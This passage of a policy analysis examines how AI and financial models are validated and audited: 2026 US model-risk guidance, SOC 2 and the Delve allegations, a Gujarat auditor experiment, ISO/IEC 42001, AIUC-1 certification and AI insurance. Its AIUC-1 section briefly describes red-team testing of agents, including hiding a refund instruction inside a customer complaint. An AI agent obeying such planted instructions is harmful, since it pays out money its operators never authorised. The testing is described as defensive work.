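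Model vendors did not always supply what banks needed. RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates models, says reviewers commonly can't interview the developer or read the code, and they often find inadequate documentation and no evidence or data from development. They may also be unable to see how a custom setting affects the results. RiskSpan warns that a vendor's documentation, which typically includes user guides, is no substitute for proper documentation of the model. The duty to check models gave banks a reason to ask for evidence, but a bank with little bargaining power could still end up testing a product it knew little about.

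### What replaced SR 11-7

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the new version draws on fifteen years of experience and is tailored to each bank's risks. The new guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation but asks less of banks in several respects.

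| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly covered | At the FDIC, those with at least $1 billion in assets | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Evidence about bought models | Banks should require it from the vendor | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, data and performance |
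| Plan for losing the vendor | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Status | Banks should confirm that their practices conform | Non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |

Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on such practices and on the formal notices they use to tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC (2026) described its accompanying changes as a way to focus on the most significant risks. A bank that skips validating a minor model therefore probably faces less risk of supervisory action than before, and has less reason to press the vendor for evidence.

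The weaker text is partly justified. A bank with few models may gain little from a full review every year, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that small banks did not have to validate models annually. However, smaller banks, like small hospitals, have little power to demand evidence from a vendor, and it is now harder for them to cite a supervisor's expectation when they ask for it.

The exclusion of generative AI may change little for a chatbot that drafts letters. Such a chatbot doesn't produce quantitative estimates, so it arguably fell outside the 2011 definition too, although the older text called for rigorous controls on such tools. The exclusion matters more when a bank uses a language model to score loan applications, which looks much like the work of a traditional model. The new text leaves the controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk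 Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the government's new name for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. It adds that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when they rely on outside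 models or on models that change continuously.

That flexibility is practical because a bank can't repeat a months-long review every time a provider updates its model. But it also lets the bank do less independent checking of the products it knows least about.

Examiners can ask about AI even without a binding standard. By June 2026 they were doing so in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and document requests from their umbrella group (Pape, 2026, *State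 bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). These may matter most to the smaller banks that the federal text now largely leaves out.

### British rules and European audit rights

The British rules are closer to the 2011 American guidance. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), in force since May 2024, covers every type of model that informs business decisions, whether the bank built or bought it and "regardless of technology". It therefore has no general exclusion for generative AI. It applies only to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital. The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, suggests that other firms may find it useful.

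KPMG (2023) says that the documentation of a bought model must be detailed enough for the bank to validate how it uses the model. Grant Thornton adds that the bank remains responsible for validation and accuracy even when a vendor supplies the model. As in the United States, the supervisor puts pressure on the vendor only through the bank.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some of banks' technology contracts to include audit rights. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect and audit the provider. It must also give the bank time to move to another supplier in an orderly way. A vendor that wants such a contract can't refuse all audits, as it could if the bank had to negotiate the right to them.

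DORA mainly covers whether services keep running and stay secure, and it sets no maximum error rate. An auditor who inspects a data centre may learn nothing about how often a model misreads a loan application. To find out, the bank would have to ask for test records or run its own test. If an audit would affect the rights of the provider's other customers, the bank and the provider can agree on another form of assurance.

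### Models whose makers reveal little

Banks increasingly have to make such checks on general-purpose models whose makers keep the weights and training data secret. In *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, Xiao (2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of these "multi-purpose bots". McKenzie (2026) warns in an opinion piece, *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have no real insight into.

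UK financial firms already depend heavily on third-party AI. The fourth survey of AI in finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), run in 2026, found it in 53% of the systems that mattered most to firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The 2024 survey put the third-party share at a third, but that covered all AI uses, so the two figures don't show how fast the dependence grew.

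The 2011 guidance suggested that banks rely more on changing the inputs and on comparisons with other models when a product's code is hidden. This also works for a language model. A bank could give it the same loan file with the paragraphs in a different order, or compare its answers with a competing model's. But two models can make the same mistake, and neither test shows whether the bank's files were in the training data.

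Comparing forecasts with outcomes is harder for a model that summarizes complaints than for one that predicts whether borrowers will repay, because someone has to read each summary to decide whether it is right. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 summaries from the current version of a model and finds 30 errors, then checks 1,000 summaries of other complaints from a new version and finds 40. Chance could easily explain the difference. With 5,000 summaries from each version, 150 errors against 200 would be much stronger evidence that the new version is worse. But at five minutes each, checking the new version's 5,000 summaries would take more than 400 hours, and the provider might release another version before the bank had finished.

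In February 2023 JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT. JPMorgan later gave staff its own tool, which used OpenAI's models. The restrictions reflected general controls on outside software, so they don't show that ChatGPT had failed validation. A bank that rejects a product after testing it has little reason to announce the decision, so outsiders can't count how many sales validation has prevented.

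### Many tests, no public result

If 300 banks buy the same credit-scoring model and each spends $50,000 on validation, they spend $15 million in total. Most of that work is repetition, and another bank that buys the model still has to start from the vendor's documents. A shared test of the model's general performance might cost $500,000. If each bank then spent $20,000 checking the model on its own customers, the total would be $6.5 million.

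Some repeated checking is useful. A model that works for salaried borrowers in one state may fail for farmers in another, just as a sepsis alert may fail at a new hospital. Separate teams may also find different faults, and if one bank persuades the vendor to fix a fault, the vendor's other customers may benefit.

But the other customers may never learn that the fault existed. The vendor can show each bank its evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and US examiners' findings about a bank are also confidential. Unravelling is less likely here because a vendor can share its figures with existing customers without publishing them. A good vendor therefore gains less from good results than it would in a public test like NIST's.

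Existing rules let banks share some of the work. In Britain, a subsidiary can rely on its parent group's validation of a shared model if it meets certain conditions, according to the Bank of England's *PS6/23*. EU rules also let several banks audit a technology provider together. Both arrangements cut costs, but the results can remain private.

Supervisors are better placed to spread what banks learn, because they can see the same product in many banks. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from trials with firms. These examples can help a bank design a better test, but a bank choosing between two credit-scoring models would need comparable results for both. Supervisors could ask banks to report errors in a common format, then publish the combined figures for each widely used product. A vendor would then have to explain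 a bad result to the whole market, including banks too small to have found the fault themselves.

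## SOC 2 security reports: what happens when the audited firm pays

American banks asked vendors for evidence partly because supervisors expected it. Software buyers began to demand outside audits of their vendors' security even though no law required them to. The usual proof is a SOC 2 report, which large American businesses now expect from almost any company that sells them software. But the vendor chooses and pays its own auditor, and in March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of these reports were fake.

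SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which fall into five groups: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. Processing integrity is the closest to reliability because it concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, but a report that covers it does not include an error rate.

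A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the safeguards were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. If a company says it takes back the laptop of everyone who leaves, the auditor checks that a sensible procedure exists and, for a Type II report, also checks whether the company took back the laptops of people who left during the period.

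Patrick McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* describes how an auditor might pick nine rows from a list of 117 departed employees and ask when the company recovered each person's laptop. If 12 of the 117 laptops had disappeared, a random sample of nine would miss all 12 about 36% of the time.

Only an independent firm of certified public accountants may sign a SOC 2 report. The audited company describes its own system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must choose the tests, record the results and write the opinion. Many companies pay for a software platform that helps them set up safeguards and collect evidence, but the platform's maker is not allowed to act as the auditor.

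### How the requirement spread

A company with a SOC 2 report often lists among its safeguards that all its vendors have one too, so it asks every vendor for a report, and those vendors ask theirs. McKenzie explains that purchasing software made this almost effortless, since a buyer can tick a box and the software sends the requests. The requirement spread from the largest corporations to start-ups selling each other $15,000 trials. One client's system sent McKenzie's own company a request for a report the company didn't have, and he had to ask for an exemption.

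AI start-ups now face the same demand. Constantin (2026) reported in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* that the compliance company Scytale put up billboards and drove an LED truck through New York's Tech Week to warn founders that their next customer would ask for SOC 2.

Buyers got nearly every vendor to obtain a SOC 2 report by refusing to deal with those that had none, as the unravelling argument predicts. But a buyer who only checks that a report exists gives vendors a reason to look for the cheapest and least demanding auditor. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account, says that many large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and the writer's employer lost several sales because it had none.

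### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells a compliance platform. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, two students who had left MIT, founded it in 2023. The company reached a valuation of $300 million and says it has more than 1,700 customers. DeepDelver claims to work for a former customer and to have investigated with people at several others.

In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers were told by email that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from the leak and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. That is 99.8% of the reports, but people have since repeated the figure as "99.8% identical", as if it measured how much text the reports share.

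DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that some customers' draft reports contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the customers had described their systems or signed anything. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* disputes the main points.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Delve supplies drafts based on auditors' templates, and licensed auditors test the safeguards and issue the final reports |
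| Customers could accept invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | The minutes were templates, which customers had to review and change |
| The auditors were Indian "certification mills" behind empty US companies | The auditors were established, accredited firms, and customers could choose their own |

The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud because, as Delve points out, compliance platforms commonly use templates. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II drafts reported no security incidents, no significant changes in key roles and no lost customers during the audit period. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million.

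These were drafts, so the auditors might have replaced the standard results after doing their own tests. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the published reports and says that only a digital signature had been added. If the same were true of the other drafts, it would be strong evidence against Delve's account. The auditors' working papers could settle the question by showing which records the auditors examined, but customers don't normally see those papers.

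### Reactions and outcome

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three well-known customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to other platforms. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April. Delve also said that a malicious actor had posed as a customer to get into its systems. That might explain how documents leaked, but it is irrelevant to whether auditors did their work.

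The next day, Kaushik apologised for gaps in the company's operations during its rapid growth, but he did not admit fraud. Infinity Compliance reports that he promised a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for every customer.

The AICPA responded by focusing more on the people who check SOC 2 auditors. Accounting firms must have another firm review their work every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* told reviewers to watch for problems as firms issue more SOC 2 reports. CertPro, a compliance company, says the AICPA planned to supervise these reviews more closely from 1 June 2026. Closer supervision may help, but a firm that signs hundreds of reports a year could still issue many before its next review.

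Buyers can do some checking themselves. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms among them. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells its own compliance platform.

Analytics Drift reported around April that neither the AICPA nor any regulator had taken formal action against Delve. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down business* (2026) still described the claims as allegations. Customers could suffer even if they knew nothing of any fraud. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable.

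### An experiment with 473 factories

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors report more honestly when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays them, which the Delve case can't show. Since 1996, the state had required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the readings to the regulator.

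The system already required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificate for a false report. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory.

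Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
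- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

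| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

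Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the factory had not hired them. So at least part of the improvement came from changing the firms' incentives, rather than from attracting more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system increase the estimated reduction, and limiting the influence of their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

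Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But auditors' readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor chosen by the factory still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally repeats the readings. An assigned auditor who isn't paid enough to take the samples may still make up the results.

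### What carries over to AI

A SOC 2 auditor has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat had under the old system, and a very low price is a warning sign in both markets. DeepDelver says Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test of whether hackers could break in. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The customer says it got an automated scan instead.

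Under Gujarat's old system, auditors were certified and had to change clients, yet they still reported what factories wanted, which also suggests that accreditation and rotation are not enough by themselves.

Repeating an audit is easier for pollution than for AI reliability. Two engineers with the same equipment at the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law sets the limit. Two testers of an AI note-taker may test it on different consultations and disagree about what counts as an error. If an auditor reports errors in 3% of 1,000 notes and a second tester finds them in 5% of another 1,000, chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the second tester may have been stricter.

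A re-check of an AI audit would therefore need the same software version, cases and marking rules. The second tester could re-mark a sample of the original notes without seeing the first auditor's marks. This would reveal careless or dishonest marking, but not whether the auditor had chosen easy cases, so the tester would also need to draw some new ones. Security controls are easier to re-check because they can be tested against simple facts, such as whether the company got the laptop back, so the Gujarat results are a better guide to SOC 2 than to certificates of AI accuracy.

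AI developers may not face comparable penalties either. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. An honest audit of an AI product will have less effect if customers keep buying the product whatever the result.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Audit reforms have usually let companies keep paying their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a board to inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

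The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes such a change for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit, oversee and assign auditors, so that a developer could no longer pick a lenient one. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The federation wants private auditors to conduct the audits under government oversight because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise.

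The Gujarat experiment included both random assignment and pooled fees, so the proposal has better evidence than one that relies on accreditation alone. But the central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would pay into such a fund, or whether they would press whoever ran it for easier audits. Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of qualified auditors, and someone who can test an AI medical note-taker may know little about software that writes code.

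Re-inspection is not one of the proposal's four main recommendations, although government oversight could include it. Re-inspection would make legal liability more effective. Suppose an auditor can save $5,000 by skipping the tests. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to make cheating unprofitable, and a small audit firm might be unable to pay that much. If someone re-checks 20% of audits and always detects the cheating, a penalty of just over $25,000 is enough.

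Because the clearinghouse would be optional, developers that expect bad results could stay out, as some legal software vendors withdrew from Vals AI's tests. Large customers could discourage this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse assigned. These customers already turn away vendors without a SOC 2 report, so they would mainly need to add a question about who chose the auditor.

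## Certificates for AI agents and the insurers behind them

A SOC 2 report covers a company's safeguards but little about how its AI behaves. Companies that sell AI can also get two newer certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent. The start-up that runs AIUC-1 also arranges insurance against agents' mistakes, so an insurer can lose money if a bad agent passes.

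### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, according to the certification body LRQA's guide for its customers, *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In the first, the auditor reviews plans and records, including who is responsible for what, how the company treats risks, and what its internal audits found. In the second, the auditor checks whether staff follow the policies.

Suppose a company's policy is to test every release of its chatbot for false answers and to get a manager's approval for any release with an error rate above 5%. The auditor picks one release and finds a test report showing a 12% error rate, a manager's signature, and a plan to improve the next version. The company followed its own policy, so the error rate does not necessarily prevent it from getting a certificate.

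Large developers took up this certificate readily. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft, for its Copilot assistant, in March 2025. Such companies already had procedures for managing risk, and the standard lets them set their own targets and keep their test results private, so they could show buyers a certificate without publishing an error rate.

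Certifiers also face outside checks. ISO/IEC (2025) published requirements for bodies that certify against the standard, adding to the general rules for certifying management systems. The general rules forbid certifiers from consulting on systems they certify.

### One agent from start to finish

Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. AIUC reproduced them in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

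A vendor that wants to certify an AI agent under AIUC-1 first has to define what the audit will cover. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Suppose the agent answers a shop's customers and can pay refunds. If the vendor certifies it without its refund tool, the certificate won't cover the part most likely to lose money.

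The next step is documentation. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written by an audit firm, AIUC's own staff help the company find missing policies and safeguards and then fill the gaps. For a payment agent, AIUC's examples of evidence are the settings that restrict it to approved tools, its transaction limits, and records of what it did with each tool. Human approval of sensitive payments is optional, as are continuous monitoring and a system that flags risky answers for a person to review.

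AIUC then tests the agent for false statements, data leaks, unsafe actions and harmful answers. A tester might ask about the shop's returns policy and look for invented terms, try to obtain another customer's address, or hide an instruction to pay a refund inside a complaint. If the agent fails, the company fixes the fault before the final audit. An auditor chosen by the company assesses the evidence and writes a report, then AIUC reviews the report and issues the certificate. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

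AIUC-1 sets no maximum error rate. It requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, with a report of the results as evidence, according to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' copy of AIUC's register. AIUC may apply its own limits when deciding whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer can't find them in the standard. AIUC-1 still goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, because someone other than the developer has to run the agent and record its errors.

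AIUC's tests include more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.06%. But if the tests were spread evenly over a dozen kinds of risk, each kind would get about 417 tests, which would only put the failure rate for that kind below about 0.7%. The tests also aren't independent. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack. Simulated attacks also don't measure how often the agent misleads customers who ask ordinary questions.

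### Retests and results

A certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests suit products that change quickly better than a yearly check. However, Mindgard reports that AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails a retest, including how long the vendor has to fix it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

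Between tests, the company decides which changes to the agent need formal approval. The standard gives a 10% shift in performance on the company's own evaluations as an example of a change large enough to need it. If an agent's accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, the shift would be just under 10%, but its errors would almost triple, from 5% to 14%.

According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified vendor Fin, a company that passes gets a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website or sales material. The standard does not require the company to publish an error rate. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, offers its certificates and reports on request, based on ConductAtlas's (2026) comparison of versions of its security page. A large customer can therefore ask for the test results, but the badge alone shows only that the agent passed.

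One requirement may even discourage publication. Companies are supposed to limit what they disclose about their systems to avoid helping attackers, and the standard lists "performance metrics" as an example of such details. But some metrics, such as the share of refund questions that an agent answers wrongly, would be of little use to attackers, unlike a detailed list of successful attacks.

### Who has a certificate

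The voice company ElevenLabs was the first company to be certified. Cursor and Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, are also certified. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for accounting firms, announced its certificate in May and was the first audit and advisory platform to earn one. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in November that BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified.

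OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among these five. AIUC-1 certifies a working agent, with its tools and permissions, not the underlying model, so it doesn't fit everything a frontier developer makes. But these developers also sell agents that write code and use other software, and they could submit those. Mindgard counts Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies "signing up early", but it describes their role as contributing technical advice to the standard, which doesn't show that their products meet it.

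Fieldguide said its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. AIUC claims less, telling the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply "a guarantee of safety" and that banks should still check how an agent works in their own systems.

### One company, several roles

The table compares who does what under the two standards.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
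|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Helps the company prepare | Anyone except the certifier | AIUC |
| Examines the evidence | Certifier | Auditor chosen by the company |
| Tests the product | Not part of the audit | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Certifier | AIUC |
| Arranges insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

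AIUC argues that insurance encourages honesty in the other roles. Reinsurance News quotes the company as saying that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on audit results, so safer systems get better terms. A certifier that only collects fees loses little when a bad product passes, at least until customers notice. AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would hurt their company.

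The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that the combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too high. AIUC's staff also help a company prepare and later judge the result, so a failed test may reflect badly on their own advice. The credit-rating comparison leaves out this problem, and the general rules for certifying management systems forbid combining these two roles.

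How much AIUC would lose from a bad certificate depends on its contract with the insurer. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer, such as Beazley, pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, which may be higher when there are fewer claims. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC receives $15,000, plus another $5,000 if there are no claims. If the agent causes a $2 million loss, the insurer pays $2 million and AIUC loses the extra $5,000. After several such claims, AIUC would also risk losing its partner, which gives it a stronger reason to certify carefully than the commission on one policy does.

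The partner has the most money at stake, so its own checks may matter more than AIUC's incentives. But insurance is sold separately from the certificate, so no insurer loses money when a certified but uninsured agent fails.

The auditors provide some independence, although AIUC decides which firms qualify. Schellman (2026) became the first auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. A new auditor starts with provisional status and must complete a witnessed audit. The vendor still picks the auditor, as with SOC 2, where the Delve allegations showed why that worries buyers. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of Schellman asks who audits the AI auditors. AIUC fills that role for AIUC-1, and it says it has "a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance".

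Repeating Edelman's test of TRUSTe on AI agents would be more informative than arguing about incentives. Once enough agents are insured, AIUC and its partners could compare the losses of certified agents with those of similar uncertified agents. If the certified agents' losses were no lower, insurers would have little reason to give them a discount.

### How a test becomes a price

An insurer needs to know how often an agent fails, how often a failure leads to a claim, and how much a claim costs. Suppose the refund agent handles a million conversations a year and 1% of them contain a false statement. If one false statement in 1,000 leads to a claim and the average claim is $5,000, the insurer should expect ten claims, costing $50,000 in total. If it needs 40% of the premium for expenses, profit and bad years, it will charge about $83,000.

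If the vendor tested the agent on easy cases and the true error rate is 3%, claims will come to $150,000 and the insurer will lose money. The insurer therefore has a reason to want an honest, large test. Using the same invented assumptions, the next table shows the range of plausible error rates for each test result.

| Cases tested | Errors found | Plausible error rate | Expected claims a year |
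|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | $10,000 to $145,000 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% | $35,000 to $70,000 |

A cautious insurer might set its price near the top of the range. The larger test would then cut the premium by at least $75,000. Marking the extra 2,700 cases at five minutes each would take 225 hours, or $22,500 at $100 an hour, so the vendor would have a good reason to pay for the test.

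Real prices are harder to set. Simulated attacks show whether an attack can succeed, but the insurer also has to guess how often criminals will try it, with few past claims to learn from. *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026) reported in August that one in five policyholders had already filed an AI-related claim, but a price also depends on the size of the claims.

Insurers also worry that many agents will fail together, because so many run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the agents fail independently, the chance of more than five losses in a year is below one in 1,000. If they all use one model and fail only when a bad update breaks them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million at once. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this risk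 unless the insurer also recorded which model each one used. AIUC recommends that financial firms and authorities track such shared dependence.

An insurer wants accurate figures for itself, but publishing them would help its rivals set their prices. It also has little reason to count errors that never lead to a claim. For example, a patient who never learns that an AI note-taker recorded the wrong drug won't sue.

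### Exclusions and cover

Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risk instead of measuring it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI from some other liability policies. Exclusions like these give companies that use AI a reason to look for separate cover, and a specialist insurer can ask for test results before offering a price.

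Other insurers have instead written AI into their policies. Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, reported in September that the insurer CFC had added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property insurance, as part of a series of changes first announced in June. With explicit wording, customers don't have to argue about whether an older policy covers AI by implication, but the wording doesn't necessarily require anyone to measure the AI's errors.

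The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, and its product, aiSure, depends much more directly on an error rate. A vendor promises its customer a level of performance, Munich Re's specialists assess the model, and the insurance pays if the model falls short. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. The vendor, customer and insurer must first agree on what counts as fraud, which payments to include and how to count the misses. The contract is private, so these details help the customer who signs it but not the rest of the market.

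AIUC links its insurance policies to a certificate, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs bought the first policy in February 2026 for its voice agents. It covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive. At its launch, AIUC said its policies would cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs' premium is not public and AIUC-1 certification has no list price, so outsiders can't check whether a better test result earns a lower premium.

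### The accountants' institute joins

In October 2026 the AICPA, which publishes the criteria for SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination of the company with an AIUC-1 assessment of its agents, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

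Combining SOC 2 with AIUC's standard makes sense for a buyer who would otherwise have to read two reports and work out where they overlap. A SOC 2 auditor can check who has access to the shop's customer records, and AIUC's testers can check whether the agent gives those records away. The AICPA's name may also persuade buyers who have never heard of AIUC. But neither standard sets a maximum error rate.

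### Signs of demand

Most claims that buyers want these certificates come from companies that sell them. Schellman says enterprise buyers increasingly include AI governance in their checks on vendors, but names no buyer. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* presents the certificate as a way to win customers' trust, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* markets it similarly. None of the three cites a contract or public tender that requires AIUC-1.

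Vendors' behaviour is better evidence because certification takes time and money. Until August 2026, Cursor's security page listed only a SOC 2 report. Cursor then added AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the information-security certificate ISO 27001. It presumably expected customers to care, but it added all three at once, so we can't tell which ones customers had asked for. BlackLine and Fieldguide sell to finance departments and accountants, who are used to outside audits, so their certificates may be weak evidence of demand from other buyers.

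Konrad (2025) reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that start-up founders had mixed reactions when AIUC launched. Zeltser, who has written about such certificates since before SOC 2 existed, considers buyers' requests the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1, but adds that a vendor might benefit from moving early even without them. If buyers start to insist on AIUC-1 as they did on SOC 2, they could also ask for the hallucination test results, since the vendor needs those results to pass.

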